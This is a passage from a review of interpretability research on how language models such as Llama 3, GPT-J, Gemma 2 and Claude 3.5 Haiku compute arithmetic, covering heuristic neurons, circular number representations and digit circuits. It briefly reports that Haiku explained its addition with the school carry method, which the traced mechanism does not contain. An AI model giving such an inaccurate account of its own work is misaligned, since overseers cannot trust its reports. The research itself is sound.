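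The next question was how much of the model's behavior this circuit explains. Let $NL$ be the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token, so that it equals 1 when the model is right. Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit $c$ with its average over all problems, and calculated

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced by its average. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. Addition, subtraction and division each needed only six attention heads, while multiplication needed 20 and reached only 0.90. The circuit still gets most of the score on a problem when it ranks the right answer a close second, so a faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that it gets 96% of the problems right.

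They then patched the neurons one by one. In layers 16 to 31, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 for each operation. Two operations share only 54% of their combined neurons, so the team treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four circuits.

### What the neurons respond to

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed a simple pattern, such as a diagonal band for all sums in a certain range. They also converted the vector that each neuron adds to the hidden state into scores for tokens, to see which numbers the neuron makes more likely. From these plots they defined five types of rule.

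| Type of rule | Example in Llama 3 8B | Tokens the neuron favors most |
|---|---|---|
| Range | the sum is between 240 and 270 | 250 to 259 |
| Remainder | the difference is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Digit pattern | the sum has 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Identical numbers | both numbers in a subtraction are the same | 0 |
| Several answers (division only) | the quotient is 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

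The first three types can apply either to the answer or to one of the two numbers in the problem. Neurons with a rule about the answer tend to directly favor answers that fit the rule. Those with a rule about a single number often don't, and Nikankin and colleagues suggest that these neurons prepare information for later layers. For instance, one neuron in layer 17 responds when either number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Of the ten tokens it favors most, nine end in 2, which doesn't help find the sum.

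An automatic procedure then labeled neurons with rules. If 1,000 of the test problems fit a rule, for example, the procedure takes the 1,000 problems that activate a neuron most and counts how many of them fit the rule. If at least 60% do, the neuron gets that rule as a label. A neuron can get several labels. For rules about the answer, the procedure first multiplies the activation by how strongly the neuron promotes the right answer. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91% got at least one label.

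That percentage depends on the threshold, which the team set by estimating by hand how many labels were wrong, and on a long list of rules that they wrote after looking at the neurons. Using the labels to predict what happens when neurons are missing provides better evidence.

### 226 − 68 in Llama 3 8B

The calculation starts at the tokens 226 and 68, where neurons in the first MLP add information about each number. One of these neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. In the middle layers, attention heads copy the two numbers to the equals sign, where the heuristic neurons can use them.

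One of those, neuron 12439 in layer 24, is highly active in subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180. It raises the scores of the tokens in that range, so it raises 158 no more than 157 or 171. Other neurons have to narrow the choice. Suppose one raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and another raises the scores of numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and only 158 has the right remainder. If each neuron adds one point, 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two.

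No neuron in this example calculates 226 − 68, and the order in which the three add their points doesn't matter. The model can also lose a rule and still answer 158 if enough others add points to it.

### Switching off the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by switching off neurons in two ways. First, they removed all the neurons labelled with a particular rule and compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule with accuracy on 100 that didn't. Before the removal, accuracy averaged 95%. It fell by an average of 29 points on the problems that fit, more than on the others. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons respond to only some of the problems that fit their rule, and because several other rules also support each problem's answer.

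In a second, more demanding test, they used only the numbers and the right answer to work out which rules apply to each problem, then switched off the neurons that best match those rules. In all four models, this lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The labels therefore help predict which neurons a given problem needs.

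They also examined why Llama 3 8B makes mistakes, using 50 problems it solved and 50 it didn't. On average, more neurons had labels that fit the problems it got wrong, so those problems didn't lack rules. But together those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less than the matching neurons did for the solved problems. The difference was small, so it explains the errors only partly.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could look at when the rules appear. They examined the copy after 23,000 training steps, the earliest with good arithmetic, and further copies up to step 143,000. The final set of neurons built up gradually. In the earlier copies, the neurons that kept their rules to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing the neurons that matched a problem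 destroyed accuracy at every stage. They found no sign that the rules replaced an older method, but they did not study training before step 23,000.

The same neurons contribute to arithmetic in different formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as bare sums, Python code and word problems. In Llama 3 8B, 784 neurons were important for addition in all three formats. When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The copied activations may simply contain the answer, since these neurons are in the layers where it is already forming.

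Naganna and colleagues also applied the labeling procedure to the shared neurons and found that the rules describe some operations much better than others. In Llama 3 8B, 594 of the 784 addition neurons (76%) got a label, compared with 95% for subtraction, 100% for multiplication and 55% for division.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar division of labor in how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million artificial neurons, called features, of which only a few are active at any time. They traced how the features influence one another, then checked the results by changing the activity of features in the real model.

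Two pathways run in parallel. The first estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The second pathway finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

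Lindsey and colleagues compare the middle step of each pathway to a lookup table. For example, the model has memorized that adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 gives a last digit of 5. When they asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they found no such steps in the model.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of references, it helps the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the feature affects the last digit.

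These findings come from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism. The method may also make the mechanism look more like a table than it is. Because only a few features are active at a time, the stand-in would tend to represent a smooth circle of last digits as separate features, each for one part of the circle.

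### Rules as readings of a circle

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama 3 8B, divides earlier work on arithmetic into two camps. One holds that models use an algorithm such as the Clock, and the other holds that they use a bag of heuristics. But researchers have reported both in GPT-J, in Pythia-6.9B and in Llama 3 models of the same size. Both descriptions could be right if the heuristics are how a circular representation of numbers appears when researchers examine one neuron at a time.

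Suppose that the hidden state contains the answer $n$ as a point on a circle of period 5. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so its input can be

$$x(n) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(n-4)}{5}\right) - 0.5$$

The input is 0.5 if $n$ leaves remainder 4 after division by 5, −0.19 for remainders 3 and 0, and −1.31 for remainders 1 and 2. The neuron's activation function turns negative inputs into values near zero, so the neuron is active only for 4, 9, 14 and so on. A plot of its activations would appear to show the rule "the answer is 4 mod 5", although its input depends only on a position on a smooth circle.

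A neuron that responds to a range of numbers could read a slower wave in the same way. The input $\cos(2\pi(n-165)/100) - 0.58$ is positive from 150 to 180, but also from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, because the wave repeats every 100 numbers. A neuron that responds only from 150 to 180 must also read something else, such as the linear part of the helix, which represents the number's size.

The labeling procedure can't distinguish a smooth wave from a sharp rule, because it uses only the problems that activate the neuron most. For example, a neuron's activation might follow a wave of period 5 in the first number, with its peak at remainder 2. The top fifth of problems by activation are then exactly those in which the first number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, so the neuron gets a perfect score for that rule even though its activation rises and falls gently. The same happens with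 longer periods, so a wave of period 100 that peaks in the sixties gets the label "6 as the tens digit".

Naganna and colleagues counted the labels of the shared addition neurons in each model. Most labels are of a kind that a circle could produce. The table gives the counts for bare sums.

| Rule | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern in the answer | 808 | 631 | 124 |
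| Remainder of the answer | 596 | 490 | 166 |
| Range of the answer | 387 | 247 | 92 |
| Digit pattern in one number | 222 | 170 | 147 |
| Range of one number | 167 | 189 | 78 |
| Remainder of one number | 17 | 11 | 32 |
| Other | 107 | 74 | 38 |

Digit patterns and remainders make up 72% or 73% of the labels in each model. A pattern that fixes only the last digit repeats every 10 numbers, and one that fixes the tens digit repeats every 100. The counts aren't a fair measure of how important each type is, because the list contains far more digit patterns than ranges. Some patterns also fix the hundreds digit and so don't repeat below 1,000. Still, the counts show that repeating rules are more than a minor part of the bag of heuristics.

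Neurons in GPT-J provide similar evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that waves and straight lines describe the inputs of the model's most influential neurons fairly well. They also found that a neuron that responds mainly to one period often raises and lowers the scores of answers with that same period.

The experiments that switched off neurons are also compatible with this reading. If a neuron reads the part of a circle where 158 lies, switching it off should hurt performance on 226 − 68 more than on a problem whose answer is elsewhere on the circle. Nikankin and colleagues would have obtained much the same result whether the neurons computed their rules independently or derived them from a shared circle.

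### What the four circles leave out

Some of the rules don't fit the helix. Circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 can't produce the rule for the neuron that detects differences divisible by 8, because 8 and 108 are at the same place on all four circles but only 8 is divisible by 8. Another neuron, in layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, responds in multiplications when a number or the product is divisible by 13. The ten tokens it favors most are all multiples of 13, including 585, 936 and 546. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to numbers near 17 and numbers near 170, which aren't close together on any of the circles but look similar when written.

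The first two examples are evidence against the helix's short list of periods, but not against periodic representations in general, because remainders after division by 8 or 13 could come from additional circles. Fu and colleagues' results for division by 3 had already suggested that Llama 3 8B has more structure than the helix. The neuron for 17 and 170 is harder to explain with additional circles. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

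Kantamneni and Tegmark raise a second objection, noting that the important neurons Nikankin's team found in Llama 3 8B have activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J. They think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm, but they didn't investigate this. However, the plots of GPT-J's neurons show their inputs, while the plots of Llama's show their activations after the gate has multiplied two readings, so the patterns aren't directly comparable. If one reading varies as a wave with the first number and the other with the second, their product forms a grid, even if both waves come from ordinary circles. Nikankin and colleagues also report similar results for GPT-J and Llama, using the same rules.

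The real disagreement is over order. In the Clock, the model first builds a representation of the sum, and later neurons read the answer from it. In the bag of heuristics, the rules contribute independently. Yet a model with ordinary MLPs can't do everything in one step. When the equals sign has only separate copies of $a$ and $b$, a neuron's input has the form $f(a) + g(b)$. Suppose that the neuron is meant to respond to every sum of 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

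$$[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are above the neuron's threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the neuron also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. In GPT-J and Pythia, a neuron can follow a precise rule about the sum only if earlier neurons have already combined the two numbers. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku follow such an order, from the inputs to the table entries to properties of the sum. The restriction doesn't apply to Llama's gated neurons, because they can multiply a reading of one number by a reading of the other.

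So a bag of heuristics must have at least two stages in some models. It is still unclear whether the first stage produces a circle that later neurons share or partial results that different neurons use separately.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

Researchers could test this by rotating the hidden state's position on the period-5 circle forward by one step, between the layers that compute the sum and those that read it, without editing the neurons themselves. If later neurons read that circle, the neuron for "4 mod 5" should then respond to sums that leave remainder 3, the neurons for the other remainders should shift by the same amount, and the answer should change accordingly. If each neuron instead computes its rule from the two original numbers, most of them should be unaffected.

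The two accounts also differ on coverage. Neurons that jointly represent a circle should have their peaks spread around it, so that their outputs add up to the right position for every sum. Independent rules could cover some pairs of numbers several times and others not at all.

Feucht and colleagues have come closest to carrying out these tests, in their study of the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose neurons whose output lies largely in the directions that carry the answer, and only then looked at when those neurons are active. The match between a neuron's period and the circle it writes to is therefore not a result of how they selected the neurons. Separate rules would not require such a match, so it is good evidence for shared circles. Groups of neurons with different periods also write in directions at right angles to one another.

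Individually, though, the same neurons look like heuristics. In questions about hours, one of a period-5 neuron's two readings is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is active when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. The product of the two readings is in effect a rule about two inputs, much like the entry for 6 + 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also supplies one of the arrows that add up to the sum's position on the circle of period 5.

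A formula for adding angles is a worse fit for the two neurons with period 2. One is active when the model adds an odd number to an even one, and the other only when both numbers are even. The second neuron doesn't respond to two odd numbers, even though their sum is also even, and this kind of gap is typical of a heuristic.

In this layer, the rules and the circles seem to be two descriptions of the same neurons, one of what each neuron does and the other of what a group of them produces together. How far this extends is uncertain. Nikankin's team counted 200 important neurons per layer for addition in Llama 3 8B, many more than 28. When Feucht and colleagues switched off everything else in the layer, most of the new errors were in sums of two large numbers, and they suspect they missed neurons with longer periods, which are the ones most likely to look like range rules. Their experiments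 with moving the circles also give only partial support, because the signal had to be greatly amplified.

Running Nikankin's labeling procedure on the 28 neurons would show directly whether each group with the same period gets a matching set of remainder and digit rules. A similar comparison in GPT-J would be even more useful, because both sides have studied that model and each of its neurons takes only one reading.

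These studies tested neither account on a model that reads numbers digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for such models, because the methods people use for long sums depend on separating a number into its digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark express a similar reservation about Gemma 2. Gemma 2 would also not need a rule as precise as "the answer is between 150 and 180" to produce the first digit of 158, because a neuron for answers from 100 to 199 would be enough.

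## Circuits in Llama, OLMo and Gemma, which split digits differently

Because Gemma 2 9B reads each digit as a separate token, Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that it must use additional algorithms to put the digits together.

Gemma 2 may not need to combine a number's digits, though. To write the 5 in 347 + 231 = 578, a model needs the hundreds digits, 3 and 2, and has to determine whether 47 + 31 reaches 100. It could copy the digits to the equals sign separately and never form a single vector for 347, in which case there would be no helix for 347. A model that reads 347 as one token could also work digit by digit, and there is evidence that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 do.

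### Circular probes for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B and on Mistral 7B, which has a single-digit tokenizer. They gave each model the numbers up to 2,000 and took the hidden state at the number's last token. For each digit position, a probe maps this state to a point in a plane. Training moves the point for a digit $t$ toward

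$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

so the angle of the point gives the digit. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers, tested them on the other 200, and repeated the experiment in other bases. In base 5, for example, 37 is written 122. Base 2,000 treats the whole number as one digit. The table shows how often the probes got every digit of a test number right.

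| Base | Llama 3 8B, average layer | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| **10** | **91%** | **96%** | **92%** | **100%** |
| 2,000 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The two models give almost the same results despite their different tokenizers. Levy and Geva conclude that both represent a number as separate digits in base 10, each on its own circle, rather than as a single value.

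The results fit a helix equally well. On a circle of period 100, the numbers from 30 to 39 share one arc, and the numbers from 40 to 49 share the next. A probe can therefore find the tens digit by checking which arc a number is on, without a separate circle for that digit. The failure in base 2,000 is also consistent with a helix, because neighboring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart and a little noise can confuse them. The wave probe of Kadlčík and colleagues recovered exact values from embeddings by combining many waves, most of which don't need such precision.

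The base-5 results are more informative, especially for Mistral. The second-to-last base-5 digit is, for example, 1 for the numbers 30 to 34, 2 for 35 to 39 and 3 for 40 to 44. Whenever the last decimal digit passes from 4 to 5, the probe's point has to turn a fifth of the way around its circle, always in the same direction. If the hidden state stored the decimal digits side by side, a given change in the last digit would instead move the point by the same straight-line shift, whatever the tens digit was. Such a shift turns points on one side of the circle clockwise and points on the other side counterclockwise, so the probe would get many numbers wrong.

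Mistral's 98% therefore suggests that its hidden state at the last digit contains combinations of digits as well as the individual digits. This is the best available evidence that a single-digit model does what Kantamneni and Tegmark expected of Gemma 2, but it is not conclusive. Even a network with random weights mixes its inputs to some extent, and Levy and Geva don't report results for an untrained copy of Mistral.

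The Llama probes, trained only on digits, were also right 68.6% of the time at the best layer on the words from "zero" to "fifty". "Twenty-two" shares no tokens with "22", so Llama seems to convert different ways of writing a number into a partly shared format.

Levy and Geva tested only Llama to see whether it uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit of 375 to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3, which should turn a 7 in the tens place into a 2. Llama then answered with exactly the intended number (here 325) in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of its answers were close to it. A comparable change along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama therefore makes some use of the circles, but the effect is weak, and Levy and Geva had to amplify the changed signal by a factor of 19 to get it.

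### Finding neurons for one digit position

A model can represent digits separately without adding them separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for groups of MLP neurons that each handle one digit position of the sum. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which have multi-digit tokenizers, and Gemma 2 9B, which has a single-digit one.

Each model received 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers with three-digit answers. Every prompt started with one solved example, and no problem involved a carry or a borrow. All four models solved at least 98.5% of the problems.

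To find neurons for the units digit, they sorted the problems by their pair of last digits. The problems 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all belong to the class 7 + 1. A neuron that helps to compute the units digit should respond similarly to all three and differently to problems in other classes. The Fisher score measures this:

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

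Here $n_c$ is the number of problems in class $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that class, and $\mu$ is its mean over all problems. The score is the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. This is the same comparison that determines whether remainders are separable, but for a single neuron. A score of 0.5 means that the pair of last digits accounts for a third of the variance in the neuron's activation. With about 1,000 problems and 55 possible pairs, a neuron unrelated to the last digits would score about 0.06.

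Baeumel and colleagues built the circuit for each digit position from every neuron that scored above a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and reported the best one for each circuit, so their results look somewhat better than they should. They considered only the layers after attention has brought the two numbers to the last token, which happens at layers 15 and 16 in Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues found that periodic features of the sum appear at the last token of Llama 3.1 8B at about the same depth.

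At the best thresholds, the digit circuits contain an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B. Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% of the neurons in a layer to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many neurons in the digit circuits therefore vary with a digit but have little influence on the answer.

Baeumel and colleagues also report that circuits for different digit positions hardly overlap, with less than 2% of the neurons belonging to more than one circuit at thresholds of 0.7 and above. This is weaker evidence of modularity than it seems, because high thresholds themselves limit overlap. A score of 0.7 means that one digit position explains 41% of a neuron's variation, so for a neuron to be in two circuits, those two positions would have to explain at least 82% of its variation. At thresholds above 1, overlap is practically impossible,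 because two positions can't each explain more than half.

### Replacing one digit of the answer

The main evidence comes from activation patching. Suppose the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578. Baeumel and colleagues replace the activations of the units circuit with those from 261 + 512 = 773 and leave all other neurons alone. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should keep its 57 and take the 3 from 773. Llama 3 8B does output 573.

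They ran this test on 200 pairs of problems for each operation. The problems in each pair shared one number, and the other number differed in all three digits. The table shows how often the model switched to exactly the expected mixture when the second number was the one that differed.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
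| Llama 3 8B | subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The results were similar when the first number differed instead. Random changes to the neurons would almost never produce such mixtures, so these rates are good evidence that the three models compute the digits at least partly separately. The tokenizers of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have a common source, so the agreement between these two models is not evidence about the effect of the tokenizer.

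The changes in probability show how cleanly the circuits separate. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the hundreds circuit in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the expected mixture of digits from the two answers rose from 0.23% to 45.79%. No other mixture gained more than about 5 percentage points. The original answer lost 77 points, of which 52 went to the mixtures and 25 to outputs that contain something from neither answer. Replacing the units and tens circuits shifted 30 and 26 points, respectively, to such outputs. In OLMo 2 7B, replacing the units circuit also raised the probability of an answer in which only the *hundreds* digit had changed, by 11 points.

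In Llama 3 70B, the interventions were cleaner, with only 7 to 9 points going to outputs outside the mixtures, but they were also weaker, and the model usually still gave its original answer. The larger model may compute each digit in more places, so neurons outside the circuit can still produce the original digit.

### What happens to the carry

None of these problems had a carry, so they couldn't show whether the circuits depend on one another when a carry links two digit positions. In an experiment on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues kept 347 + 231 = 578 as the original problem but took the units circuit from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 leaves a 2 and carries a 1. The answer would change to 582 if the units circuit also contained the carry, or to 572 if it contained only the digit.

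Answers like 572 gained far more probability than answers like 582. The same happened one position to the left. With the tens circuit from 347 + 482 = 829, the model favored 528 over 628. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

The experiment also bears on the helix, although they don't discuss this. If the intervention had turned only the fast circles (periods 2, 5 and 10) and left the slower ones at 78, the model would tend to choose 82, the nearest number that ends in 2. It is 4 away, while 72 is 6 away. For other pairs of digits, the answer without the carry would be nearer. The two cases are about equally common across all pairs, so the helix would produce the carried answer about half the time.

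The model favored the answer without the carry, so its tens digit appears to be more fixed than it would be on a smooth circle of period 100. The tens neurons may respond to whole blocks such as 70 to 79, with about the same response to 71 as to 78. Such a pattern would still repeat, but a single wave wouldn't describe its sharp edges well.

### Heuristics as parts of digit circuits

These sharp responses resemble the rules in the bag of heuristics, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the neurons Nikankin's team described are parts of digit circuits. They plotted the activations of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. A neuron in the units circuit of layer 19 responds to even answers, and one in the hundreds circuit of layer 23 responds to answers from 900 to 999. Both look like general rules about numbers, but the last digit alone determines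 whether an answer is even, and the first digit alone determines whether a three-digit answer is in the 900s.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) supports part of this with a different method. It traces which neurons contribute to sums of numbers up to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and finds separate neurons for the units digit, the tens digit and whether the sum is even. The neurons weren't selected for their sensitivity to digits, so this evidence is less circular than the plots.

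The suggestion can't cover all the heuristics, because a neuron for sums between 240 and 270 depends on the hundreds and tens digits together, and a neuron for differences divisible by 8 depends on all three digits. Baeumel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and didn't count how many heuristic neurons fit a single digit position.

### Digit directions that rotate with the context

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, tested whether Llama 3 8B computes each digit of a three-digit sum independently. If it does, changing the tens digit from 2 to 5 should require the same change to the hidden state in 423 as in 723.

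Yan first found the layers where the last token already holds the information needed for the answer. Copying that token's hidden state from another problem had no effect on the answer up to layer 16, but from layer 17 on it always made the model give the other problem's answer. Switching off attention in all layers from 18 on left at least 99.9% of the answers correct, so these layers must finish the calculation almost entirely with their MLPs.

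In these later layers, Yan looked for a direction in the hidden state for each value of a digit. The direction for "the tens digit is 5" is the average state of sums whose tens digit is 5 minus the average state of sums with other tens digits. Yan calculated these directions separately for each hundreds digit, so changing 423 to 453 means subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the direction for 5, both taken from sums in the 400s.

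This worked well, but directions taken from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed, especially for large changes. They worked after Yan rotated them with a map fitted to the new context. Random rotations and rotations fitted to the wrong context didn't help.

In a similar comparison for the sum of the last digits, the directions differed more between problems with different tens digits at layer 28 than at layer 17. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.94 at layer 17 and 0.41 at layer 28. After the rotation, it was at least 0.99 at both layers.

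The digits are therefore nearly separate when the MLPs take over, and become more entangled toward the output. This increasing entanglement makes sense for a model that has to choose a single token such as 453, and may help explain why replacing one digit circuit often didn't produce a clean mixture.

A helix could produce Yan's rotations, although they are not rotations around a number circle. On a circle of period 100, going from 23 to 26 moves the point in the opposite direction from going from 73 to 76. The direction of this movement turns by 36° with each step in the tens digit. On a circle of period 10, the movement is the same in every context. Together, the two circles would give digit directions that differ between contexts by a rotation.

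Yan didn't test whether the fitted rotations follow these 36° steps. Without that test, the rotations are weak evidence for circles, because a rotation can match any two sets of directions that have the same angles among themselves. A rotation would fit ten digit directions all at right angles to one another as well as it would fit ten directions around a circle.

### One digit at a time in Gemma 2

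Baeumel and colleagues treated Gemma 2 9B separately, in an appendix. They looked at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes the first digit of the answer. Information about the numbers reaches the end of the prompt at layer 28 of 42, and from that layer on, the three digit positions look very different.

| Digit position | Circuit while Gemma 2 writes the first digit |
|---|---|
| Hundreds | 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in a layer on average, up to the last layer |
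| Tens | large in layers 28 to 31, then shrinks sharply |
| Units | none |

Gemma 2 outputs only the 5 of 578 at this step, so it makes sense that the hundreds circuit dominates. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens circuit checks for a carry into the hundreds. This fits *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), which used probes on Gemma and Mistral and found that the next digit of the answer was only partly represented and the one after it hardly at all.

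They then replaced the hundreds circuit's activations with those from another problem. The probability of that problem's hundreds digit rose by 87 to 92 percentage points, far more than in any of the multi-digit models. They call this test somewhat trivial because the circuit contains most of the neurons in the layers they changed. Replacing that many neurons should change the answer whether or not the model has separate circuits.

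The test also cannot provide the evidence that made the Llama results convincing. In Llama, the hundreds digit changed while the tens and units digits in the same output token stayed the same. Gemma 2 outputs only one digit per pass, so there were no other digits to stay the same.

The abstract of *Modular Arithmetic* says that digit circuits exist regardless of how a model tokenizes numbers. The evidence supports this for multi-digit models of different sizes, but not for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 also has neurons that are sensitive to particular digit positions, but it hasn't been shown to have three modules that produce three digits independently. In their 2026 follow-up, Baeumel and colleagues instead write that multi-digit models develop three pathways and single-digit models only one, and suggest that the difference comes from what each model has to output in one pass.

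Even the claim that Gemma 2 has one pathway needs further testing, because Baeumel and colleagues examined only the step that produces the first digit. When Gemma 2 goes on to write the 7 and the 8, it could reuse the same neurons, or it could use different neurons for each column, which would mean it has three circuits that are active at different times. Computing Fisher scores at all three steps would show which is right, and replacing the tens neurons during the first step would show whether they influence the first digit.

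### Evidence for circles in single-digit models

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the numbers in a sum in GPT-J and then patched it into the model. No published study appears to have done the same in Gemma, Qwen, Mistral or Llama 2. Apart from Levy and Geva's probes on Mistral, the evidence about circles in models that split numbers into single digits is indirect.

The most detailed evidence comes from Qwen3-4B. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the model 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and examined its last-layer hidden states as it wrote a digit in the middle of the answer. They plotted these states with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map.

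The states form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, the states group by the carry from the column to the right, which can be 0, 1 or 2. States with the same column sum form a thread that runs through neighboring clusters. For example, a column that adds up to 1 gives the digit 1 without a carry, 2 with a carry of 1, and 3 with a carry of 2.

Position along a thread also varies smoothly with how close the columns to the right are to producing the next carry. Wen and colleagues confirmed that this order affects the output by pushing hidden states along one thread, which made the model write 5 instead of 4. States already near the boundary needed a smaller push.

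A circle of period 100 would give a similar gradient, since 39 lies at the end of the thirties, next to 40. But Wen and colleagues also found that the clusters for 0 and 9 are far apart, and contrasted this with a clock face, on which they would be neighbors. This is only weak evidence against circles, because UMAP mainly preserves which points are close together, and large distances are unreliable. The last layer is also a poor place to look for a helix, because the states there mostly reflect the choice of the next token. GPT-J's helix for the sum is clearest in the middle layers.

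A model trained specifically on multiplication provides evidence of circles for single digits. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a network trained with implicit chain of thought, a method that gradually removes written intermediate steps from the training examples. In its last layer, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits forming one pentagon and the odd digits the other. Waves of period 5 and period 2 together produce this shape. A comparison network trained without the intermediate steps showed no obvious pattern.

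The prism shows that a network can arrange digits in circles when each digit is a separate unit, but it doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text do so or combine 3 and 7 into a point for 37.

Comparing Llama 2 7B with Llama 3 8B would be most useful, but no study of their number representations appears to exist either. Both models have 32 layers and gated MLPs, and they split numbers differently. Comparing them would isolate the tokenizer's effect better than comparing Llama 3 with Gemma 2, though not completely, because their training text also differs.

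Patching a helix into Llama 2 or Gemma 2 would also require a change to the method, because these models split numbers into single digits. In GPT-J, attention can get the number 37 only from the token 37, but in these models it can read the 3 and the 7 separately. Replacing the state at the 7 with a helix for 52 might therefore change only the last digit of the number the model adds. The sum would then change as though the number were 32, which would mean the model reads the digits separately, even if a helix fits the hidden state well. If the sum instead changed as though the number were 52, attention would be reading a combined representation at the last digit.

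## What arithmetic errors show about tokenization

Interventions need access to a model's weights, but anyone can collect a model's wrong answers. These can help distinguish two procedures that would fail on different problems. Suppose a model answers 75 to 37 + 48. If it adds column by column, it may have left out the 1 carried from 7 + 8. If it adds positions on circles, it may have picked 75 because 75 is close to the correct answer, 85, on all four circles. One such answer doesn't reveal the method. But a model can only leave out a carry when the last digits add up to 10 or more, while it could pick a neighbor on a circle with any digits, so a large set of errors can distinguish the two methods.

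Errors also have limits as evidence. They come from problems that are hard for the model, where it may not use its usual method. Some errors have little to do with the model's method, such as those involving the few badly formed number embeddings in Llama 3 1B. Written reasoning can also hide what a model does in a single pass. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right with maximal reasoning and 76.6% with minimal reasoning.

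### Commas in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

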